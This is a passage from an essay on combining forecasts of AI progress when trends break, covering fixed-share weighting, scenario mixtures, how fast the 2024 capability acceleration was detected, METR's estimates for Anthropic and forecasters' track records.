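Economists mostly use these methods to fit forecasting models, but they work equally well on forecasters' past errors. Qian and colleagues, for example, based weights on only the last 20 points. An alternative is to use the full history until a statistical test detects a break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, 2013) compared the two strategies. Their monitoring method adds up a model's errors as they arrive and signals a break when the total drifts too far from zero. It then gradually shifts weight from a model fitted to the full history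 to one fitted only to data since the break.

The table shows some of their results for simulated series. Each number is the typical forecast error relative to a model that uses the full history and ignores breaks, so lower is better.

| Method | No break | Large jump in level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Last 20 points only | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Average over all windows | 1.01 | 0.84 |
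| Slow discounting (5% a period) | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| Fast discounting (10–30% a period) | 1.25 | 0.80 |

Monitoring did no harm when the series was stable, but it captured little of the possible gain after a break because it needs time to detect the break and then to collect new data. Averaging over windows added almost no error when there was no break and removed 16% of the error after one.

Eklund and colleagues found much the same in 94 British economic series, about a third of which contained breaks. Averaging over windows reduced the typical error by 8–10%, monitoring reduced it by 2–3%, and fast discounting increased it by 3–5%. The case for forgetting old data was weaker in the United States, where only six of 97 series had detectable breaks. There, averaging over windows ranged from 3% worse than using the full history to 5% better, depending on the period. Averaging was also riskier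 than monitoring. It increased the error by 30% on its worst British series, while monitoring never increased it by more than 5%.

Eklund and colleagues also report that Pesaran and Pick (2011) found averaging across windows better than using any single window in almost all cases. Averaging is especially attractive for AI forecasts because too few questions have resolved to work out which window would have been best.

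### The fixed-share rule

Computer scientists developed another way to forget, which they call fixed share. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, wanted a pool that would do nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which forecaster to follow and when to switch. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the rule in two steps. After each question resolves, the first step multiplies each forecaster's weight wⱼ by a factor that shrinks with the forecaster's loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

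vⱼ = wⱼ · e^(−η·lossⱼ) / Σ wᵢ · e^(−η·lossᵢ).

The next step mixes in a share α of equal weights. With n forecasters, the new weight is

(1 − α) · vⱼ + α/n.

The learning rate η sets how strongly the weights react to each result. If η is 1 and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the first step multiplies each forecaster's weight by that probability. This is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 it would be the only update to the weights.

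Suppose two forecasters predict each quarter whether AI progress will beat the old trend. One always says 75% and the other always says 25%, so each result favors one of them by three to one. Progress beats the trend for ten quarters in a row and then falls short every quarter after that.

With α = 0, the second forecaster's weight is only 1/59,050 when the trend changes after ten questions. The second forecaster then needs ten more questions to draw level and an eleventh to take the lead, which takes almost three years if the questions are quarterly. With α = 0.1, the second forecaster's weight is still 7% when the trend changes. It rises to 22% after one question under the new trend, 47% after two and 70% after three.

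Without sharing, the weights change as the two traders' wealth did in the earlier market example. Fixed share is like taking 10% of every trader's money after each bet and dividing it equally among them.

The next table compares the rules over 20 questions. It shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each pool gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. Someone who always knew which forecaster to follow would score 75%.

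| Weights | Trend changes after ten questions | Trend never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Updated without sharing | 43% | 72% |
| Fixed share, α = 0.1 | 62% | 69% |

After a trend breaks, ordinary updating does worse than not updating at all. Fixed share loses three percentage points if the trend holds and gains 19 if it breaks.

Herbster and Warmuth proved a general limit on how much more the rule can lose than perfect switching would. The limit grows with the number of switches, but for a given number of switches it grows only logarithmically with the number of questions. This makes the limit useful if breaks are rare, but much less useful if the best forecaster changes every quarter.

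Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives α as the probability that the best forecaster will change before the next question, in a version of the rule where all the shared weight goes to the other forecasters. The best value is the number of changes divided by the number of opportunities for one. If the shared weight is instead divided equally between two forecasters, half of it returns to the one who gave it up, so α = 0.1 corresponds to a 5% chance of a change per question, or one change every five years on average for a quarterly question. Someone who expects a change every two years would set α = 0.25.

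### Weights for each regime

Fixed share keeps no record of which weights worked after an earlier break. If AI progress alternated between fast and slow periods, it would be better to learn a set of weights for each and switch between them. Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, developed a method for this. The current regime, or type of period, can't be observed directly, so the method estimates the probability of each regime from the data and sets the weights accordingly. Suppose a trend model should get 80% of the weight in a steady period and 30% in a turbulent one, with the rest going to a survey. If there is a 40% chance that the current period is turbulent, the trend model gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%.

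Elliott and Timmermann combined surveys with statistical models in this way and found that the method performed well for a variety of economic variables. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010) point out in *Forecast Combinations* that survey participants can react quickly to a change, or even anticipate one that a government has announced, whereas a model with fixed parameters needs time to adjust. Models may make better use of the data while conditions are stable. But across 14 US economic variables and four horizons, a simple average of survey forecasts beat the best model in 36 of 56 cases, and adding the models to the surveys did not consistently help. The survey was quarterly, so its participants had more chances to react than most AI panels do.

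More recently, Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, estimated separate weights for different regimes in the European Central Bank's survey and beat equal weights. But their method accounts only for breaks that have already happened, and the main worry for a forecast of AGI is a break between the forecast and the outcome.

Estimating regime-switching weights also requires enough data from each regime. Economies have had many recessions, but the arrival of reasoning models is the only clear change of pace in the AI capability data so far, and no one has yet seen a return to the slower trend. Even in a study built around changing regimes, *The Economic and Statistical Value of Forecast Combinations Under Regime Switching*, Guidolin and Na (2008) found that the best combinations estimated weights as little as possible or not at all.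 For AI, this favors fixed share or averaging over windows.

### Mixing scenarios

All these rules wait for a break to show up in resolved questions. Forecasts for 2030 or 2050 need some allowance for breaks that haven't happened yet. The scenario mixture makes this allowance explicit:

P = π · P(event if the trend breaks) + (1 − π) · P(event if it holds),

where π is the probability of a break before the forecast's date. A break can be a speed-up or a slowdown, and these have opposite effects on most AI forecasts, so they should normally be separate scenarios with their own probabilities. The formula then has three terms, with weights that add up to one.

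Some of the conditional forecasts can come from models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if computing power grew more slowly and AI didn't rapidly improve its own software, AI would reach an 80% time horizon of one month seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. An analyst can use that date in the slowdown scenario without deciding how likely a slowdown is.

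Human forecasters should give both conditional forecasts and π, because people with very different beliefs can give the same overall probability, such as a 30% chance of AGI by 2035.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a speed-up (π) | 50% | 10% |
| AGI if progress speeds up | 50% | 75% |
| AGI if it doesn't | 10% | 25% |
| Overall | 30% | 30% |

Any news about the trend will make the two forecasters' estimates diverge, even though they seem to agree now. If everyone accepts that a speed-up has begun, the first forecaster should move to 50% and the second to 75%. An analyst who has all the parts of each forecast can update the pool the same day, while one who collected only the overall forecasts would have to run a new survey to find this out.

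Separate answers also let the analyst ask different people about different parts. Those who follow AI research closely may be best at judging whether progress is speeding up, while economists may know more about the consequences. But the result then depends on the pooling method. Averaging each row of the table and putting the averages into the formula gives 31%, while averaging the overall forecasts gives 30%. To get 30% from the separate answers, the analyst has to give more weight in each scenario to the people who thought it more likely. This seems right if people who believe in a scenario tend to understand it better. Equal weights make more sense if someone can doubt that a speed-up will happen and still know what it would bring.

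### Two surveys with conditional forecasts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected all of these parts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their respondents included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters. The survey described three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

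| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| Median annual US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as the economists' overall median, so the group as a whole was consistent, though many individuals were not. An overall forecast has to be wide enough to include the outcomes of the rapid scenario in proportion to their probability. Depending on the question, 11–21% of the economists' overall forecasts were too narrow to do this, even though the researchers had invited people to correct inconsistent answers. Superforecasters tended to make fewer of these errors. Some of the apparent errors may come from the curves the researchers fitted to people's answers.

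In the survey, economists' differences over what growth would be within a scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance in their growth forecasts for 2030. Differences over how likely the rapid scenario is accounted for only 0.3%, and most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Settling how fast AI will improve would therefore leave most of the disagreement about growth in place. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different kinds of AI under the same scenario label, which would make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics.

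A smaller study found that forecasts can sometimes move closer together when forecasters assume the same condition. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI would do better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

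This suggests that the groups had mostly disagreed about whether such AI would arrive. If the superforecasters' medians were one person's forecast, that person could have given such AI at most a 44% chance of arriving, since 44% of 18% is already 8%. The experts' median hardly moved, which is harder to interpret. They may have already thought such AI was almost certain, or thought its arrival would hardly change the chance of acceleration. With only eight experts, the small change could also be an accident of using medians.

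The same method didn't resolve their disagreement about effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. The survey of economists also suggests that people can agree that AI will speed up and still expect very different effects. For such questions, a better estimate of π will improve the pooled forecast only slightly.

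### Guesses, scores and false alarms

π is itself a guess. The middle half of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario ran from about 7% to 20%, and nobody has a long record of predicting breaks in AI. But a forecaster who gives only an overall probability has also guessed π, without writing it down. Writing it down shows how much it affects the pool. If the conditional forecasts are 60% and 20%, raising π from 20% to 40% moves the pool from 28% to 36%. If they are 32% and 28%, the same change moves it by less than one point, so there is no need to argue about π. Some evidence also bears on π. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

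The share α in fixed share is a guess of the same kind, though data can gradually correct it. Bousquet shows how to start with a range of possible values and learn which fits best. The extra loss from doing this grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions.

Scoring is a more serious problem. If the trend holds, forecasts of what would have happened after a break never resolve, so people can make wild claims about breaks without hurting their record. This problem has only partial solutions. If the trend does break, forecasters may dispute whether the change was large enough to count, but a survey can manage this by defining a break in advance, for instance as a full year in which the time horizon keeps doubling in less than three months.

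One option is to use conditions that will resolve soon. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey about a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and specialists predicted them and said how different results would change their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to language models to complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. When 65 of the forecasters answered again three months later, the median risk estimate had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six had lowered their estimates, 30 had left them unchanged and nine had raised them.

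A survey like this can check whether people change their minds as they said they would, but not whether 0.2% is right. For AI progress, forecasters could say now how their AGI dates would change if the time horizon doubled twice in the next six months, then give their dates again after six months.

The third objection is that if older results lose influence quickly, the weights will shift in response to noise. The poor results for fast discounting support this objection, and fixed share has the same problem. Suppose the trend never changes and the forecaster who says 75% is exactly right, so progress beats the trend in 75% of quarters. With α = 0.1, the other forecaster still gets the larger weight if progress fails to beat the trend for three quarters in a row. The chance of at least one such run in 20 questions is 20%.

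With a smaller α of 0.02, the lead changes only after four disappointing quarters, and the chance of such a run falls to 5%. After a real break, the better forecaster would take the lead only one question later than with the larger α. Analysts should also count questions that depend on the same event as one question, because otherwise a single strong model could move nearly all the weight in a day.

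### When to leave the scenarios unpooled

Whether a decision-maker needs the pooled number depends on the decision. Suppose a government can pay $1 billion now for a precaution that will save $10 billion if AGI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. It should pay if the pooled probability of AGI by 2030 is above 10%, regardless of which scenario that probability comes from.

Pooling is less helpful when each scenario calls for a different plan. If AGI will arrive in 2028 after a speed-up and in 2044 otherwise, and the two are equally likely, the average date is 2036. A retraining program designed for 2036 would be eight years late or eight years early. It would be better to see both dates, take the steps useful in either case, and delay the expensive ones until the trend is clearer, provided that waiting doesn't do too much harm. Karger and colleagues make a similar argument about economic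 policy. Small adjustments to existing programs may be enough if AI progress is slow, but under rapid progress the range of outcomes is too wide for governments to plan only for the median. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for the share of American adults in the labor force in 2050 is 55%, down from 62% now, but their pooled distribution gives about a 15% chance that it will be below 45%.

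Decision-makers should also see the scenarios separately when forecasters agree about the consequences of a break but not about its probability. They can then apply their own value of π. The forecasters' values should still appear next to the scenarios, because otherwise decision-makers can easily plan for whichever scenario is most convenient.

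## Can a break be recognised in time?

Forecasters can react to a break by shifting weight toward whoever predicted the new trend, or by raising the probability of a speed-up scenario. Neither response helps if they notice the break only after their forecasts have resolved. The 2024 acceleration is the best case for measuring this delay, because researchers have since dated it and several published estimates along the way.

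### Eleven months to suspect it, 22 to confirm it

To date the break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then a line with a single bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The bent line fitted best with the bend at April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Both the date and the speed-up are uncertain, with 90% intervals of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

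By March 2025, 11 months after the estimated break, METR suspected that time horizons might be doubling every three to five months instead of every seven, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a later blog post, calls that early estimate pretty speculative. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, and concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

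Stronger evidence came in January 2026, after almost 22 months. METR's revised estimates gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* treats this as confirmation. METR was more cautious and attributed part of the change to its new mix of tasks, but even the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days.

The delay in recognising a break looks shorter if the break is dated later. Epoch AI dated the break in METR's data to October 2024, only five months before METR first suspected it and 15 months before the revised estimates.

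By January 2026, a forecast that extended the old ECI line from April 2024 would have been about 13 points too low, or roughly a year and a half of progress at the old pace. The 22-month delay in confirming the break was too long for someone predicting the best score a year ahead, but it is tolerable for someone predicting AGI in the 2040s.

Forecasters could have given a break some probability before then, and they should still have been uncertain afterwards. Epoch AI's comparison gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favor of a break, so the data multiply the odds of a break by that much. Someone who had given a break a 20% chance should have moved only to 59%, even with 20 months of data from after it.

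### Where the delay comes from

A rough formula helps explain why detection is slow. Assume that forecasters know the old slope exactly and wait until the new slope differs from it by two standard errors. If r record-setting models appear each year and typically miss the trend line by σ points, a change in slope of Δ points a year will take about

T = (6.9 · σ / (Δ · √r))^(2/3)

years to show. Since April 2024, about seven models a year have set ECI records, and they have typically missed the line by about 2 points. With a change in slope of 7.1 points a year, the formula gives ten months, close to the time METR took to become suspicious. The true wait is somewhat longer, because nobody knows the old slope exactly and scores arrive late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a model's release, and that METR skips some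 models entirely.

Detection could be much faster with better data. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) simulated models whose true capability rises at a steady rate that suddenly doubles, while new benchmarks get harder at a steady pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated capability from the rest, fitted a line with one bend, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it. With moderate noise, and with every model accelerating, they detected the doubling within two to three months.

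Their example settings include 60 models a year and very little scatter around the trend. With those settings, the formula also gives a wait of just over two months. A break in the real ECI takes longer to recognise, mainly because only about seven models a year set records.

When Ho and colleagues raised the noise eightfold, detection took 4.1 times as long on average, close to the fourfold increase the formula gives. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling, although the formula suggests that it should be much easier.

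The simulation also assumes a sudden change. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper, says that real accelerations might be more gradual and would need other methods. If AI speeds up AI research a little more each month, the trend may curve without a distinct bend, and forecasters may mistake the curve for a run of good models.

### False alarms and missed breaks

A sensitive detector will often report a break when nothing has changed. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

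How much an alarm should change a forecast depends on this rate. The table assumes that the chance of a break was 20% before the alarm and that the detector catches 90% of real breaks.

| False-alarm rate | Chance of a real break after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 14% | 62% |
| 38% | 37% |
| 54% | 29% |

At the average rate, an alarm justifies raising the probability of the break scenario from 20% to 37%, but not abandoning the old trend. Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more common. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every month for a year, would give at least one false alarm 46% of the time if the monthly results were independent. The true figure would be lower, because each month's data mostly repeat the last month's, but still well above 5%.

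A detector that requires stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more real breaks. Ho and colleagues ran their detector on the actual benchmark data and found a bend in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. Their threshold was 2, so the detector would not have flagged the acceleration under debate. An analyst would have learned far more from the estimate of 1.95 than from the absence of an alarm.

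### What kind of break it was

Forecasters who have noticed a break still have to decide what to extrapolate. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves: a straight line, a line that could bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five smooth curves that get steeper. The five ranged from one that accelerates very gradually to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

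A more flexible curve can usually fit past data better, whether or not it predicts well. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on their errors up to six months ahead. It ran this test on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

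Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the first three measures. This is consistent with reasoning models having caused the break, although they first appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The dates may still be compatible, because the fitted line can bend but not jump. If the real change was a jump in September followed by faster growth, the best-fitting bend would tend to come before September.

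On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, which is not what companies have recently trained them for. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the other measures suggest, especially since those measures mostly cover programming and math, where computers can easily check answers. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

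Several of the steepening curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, and it isn't easy to distinguish them by their six-month errors. Suppose two curves both rose 14 points in the past year, and one keeps that pace while the other's pace grows by 20% a year. After six months they differ by only one point, less than the typical scatter of the ECI records. After five years they differ by 55 points. So the April test gives good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but little evidence about whether it will keep speeding up.

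### A second acceleration at Anthropic

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had estimated 3.5 months for recent models at the start of the year, so the new figure isn't evidence of another break. They also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

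METR's assessment of Anthropic points to another break. It used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period falls almost entirely after the 2024 break, so this would be a second acceleration.

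The estimate depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR thought a doubling likely but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

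Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, and METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment, much as they would with any other expert.

The visible data can also be read differently. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, made it 1.69 times as steep. dprkay still thinks progress is now about twice as fast, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

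A one-time jump at Mythos, with no change of pace, fits the data less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that such a jump could fit the public models alone, but it doesn't fit the internal models on METR's chart. Including those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The forecast depends on which of these readings is right. If the earlier pace was about 15 points a year, slopes 1.63 and 1.9 times as steep give forecasts that differ by 4 points after a year. If progress instead returned to the old pace after a jump, it would be more than 13 points behind the faster of those forecasts after a year.

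METR's estimate came 13 months after October 2025, compared with 22 months for the 2024 break. METR had unusual help, as its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw scores for unreleased models. People inside the company could have noticed even earlier. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

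As with the 1.95 in the benchmark data, applying a threshold of 2 reduced a useful estimate to a reassuring "no". Anthropic's safety policy also sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling, if AI is plausibly responsible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic's own monitoring missed the break for months, even though the company had far better data than any outside forecaster.

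### What a slowdown would look like

Forecasters may soon face the opposite problem, because some of what drove the recent acceleration can't continue for long. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies got a temporary boost from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. At first this used only a small share of the computing power for training, so companies could expand it much faster than the total. If it grew tenfold each year while the total grew fourfold, its share would rise from 5% to 78% in three years, and after that it could grow hardly any faster than the total. dprkay thinks the share is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

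The total may slow down too. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that continuing to expand computing power at the current rate after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Ho and colleagues also say their extrapolation could fail if growth in computing power slows. But AI's growing contribution to research could make up for that slower growth, and the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 suggests that companies can find large improvements without more computing power.

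If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as the old trend predicted. They would stay ahead of that trend even if the doubling time then went back to seven months, so forecasters who reacted to the slowdown by returning to their pre-2024 forecasts would be too pessimistic.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. METR's November 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of it yet, but early signs would be hard to see. The table compares the two doubling times, starting from a time horizon of ten hours.

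| Months later | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 hours | 13 hours |
| 6 | 33 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 | 108 hours | 33 hours |

After six months the faster trend is 1.8 times as high as the slower one, but a single measurement can't reliably detect a gap of that size. The upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times its central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5.5 times for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra describes as having nearly exhausted the test. Models on the slower trend would take about eight months to fall clearly below the faster one if intervals were as wide as the first, and 17 months if they were as wide as the second. Measuring several models helps, but less than it seems to, because they are all tested on the same tasks.

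The 80% time horizon might show a slowdown before the 50% horizon does. The two had risen together, but commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that after o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth rate while the 50% horizon kept growing at the faster rate. New models might have been attempting longer tasks without becoming reliable at them, but the difference could also be noise in the 50% estimates.

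Companies' internal data are another possible source of evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations implied. These data cover only four months at one company, and real research tasks may differ from METR's in ways unrelated to a slowdown.

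On the ECI, a slowdown would take longer to detect than a speed-up of the same size, because fewer models would set records. Fewer than three a year did before April 2024. At that rate, the formula gives about 14 months to detect a return to the old slope, compared with ten for the acceleration. But a lack of new records is itself evidence of a slowdown. If records arrive at random, the chance of a six-month gap is 3% at seven records a year and 27% at 2.6. Six months without a record would therefore multiply the odds of a slowdown by nine, well before anyone could measure the new slope.

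That gap could also be a false alarm. Companies already have internal models stronger than the ones they release, and if they hold back more of them, the public record could stall while progress continues. Forecasters can partly guard against this by watching causes as well as benchmark scores. Chip orders and the share of training devoted to reinforcement learning should change before scores do, and forecasters would know about a legal pause as soon as it was announced.

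## Does past accuracy carry over when the trend breaks?

An analyst who notices a break in time still has to decide whose forecasts to trust afterwards. Performance weights help only if the most accurate forecasters before the break usually remain the most accurate after it. In the earlier example of two forecasters, performance weights beat equal weights only if the chance of the two swapping ranks was below one in four. Nobody has measured that chance for AI forecasters, but researchers have tested track records through the recent AI speed-up, the waves of the COVID-19 pandemic and the economic shock of 2020.

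### A tournament that ran into the speed-up

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The participants made their AI forecasts before ChatGPT existed and almost two years before the acceleration of 2024, so their record covers a break in the trend.

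The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to four outcomes that AI later achieved. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

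| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An analyst who started with equal weights on the two groups and updated them by Bayes' rule would have given the experts 98.5% of the weight after these four outcomes. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If the analyst had counted them as a single outcome, using the typical ratio between the groups' probabilities, the experts would have received 74%.

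Weights like these would have made the combined forecast worse on the tournament's climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both groups expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. As a result, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

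Across all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But an analyst who had seen only the climate results might have concluded that specialists oversell their own technology, and marked down the AI experts' forecasts. That would have made a pool that was already too pessimistic about AI even more pessimistic.

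A track record on AI questions alone may not show which group to favor either. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021, starting with MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters in these contests underestimated progress, and experts underestimated it even more. Weights based on these contests would therefore favor skilled forecasters over experts, while weights based on the XPT's AI questions would do the reverse. The two groups of experts were different people, which is a reason to keep records for individuals instead of groups.

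Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing a group of forecasters. The median of the XPT forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, more than five times the largest gap between groups. There was only weak evidence that the median beat a rule predicting no change, and none that it beat a rule extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule.

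The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Success on questions like these is poor evidence that a trend line will do well on AI after a break, so this record is a weak reason to give the trend line more weight than any panelist.

### From short-term questions to long-term ones

The tournament also asked about catastrophes by 2100. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks, so weighting participants by accuracy would hardly have changed the XPT's average estimates of those risks, even if it helped on short-term questions.

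The study could have missed a modest relationship, though. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck in the accuracy scores makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one. If half of the variation in the scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would be measured as about 0.14, which is below that threshold.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

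Epoch AI explains that people can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. The two could agree about next year's scores, earn identical track records, and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive. Resolving more benchmark questions would show who predicts benchmarks well, but it wouldn't settle that disagreement.

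### COVID-19 deaths and cases

Epidemics provide far more data on what happens to performance weights at turning points. From April 2020, teams from universities, companies and government sent the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub weekly forecasts of deaths in each state up to four weeks ahead, and that July they added forecasts of cases. The Hub pooled the forecasts, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the result.

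Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub should weight teams by their recent accuracy. They scored each team on the past 12 weeks with a measure that penalizes wide ranges as well as ranges that miss the outcome. Dividing a team's score by that of a naive forecast, which carries the latest number forward, gives a relative error s. The ten best teams then received weights proportional to

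e^(−θ·s).

When θ is 0, all teams get equal weight. Larger values shift weight toward teams with lower relative errors. If two teams have relative errors of 0.7 and 1.0, a θ of 5 gives the better one 82% of the weight. Each week, the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the previous 12 weeks.

The method was developed on data up to April 2021 and then tested, without further changes, on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The table compares the weighted pools with the unweighted median of all teams.

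| Forecasts | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| US, development period | Better | Better |
| US, new forecasts | Better | Worse |
| Europe, new forecasts | Worse | Worse |

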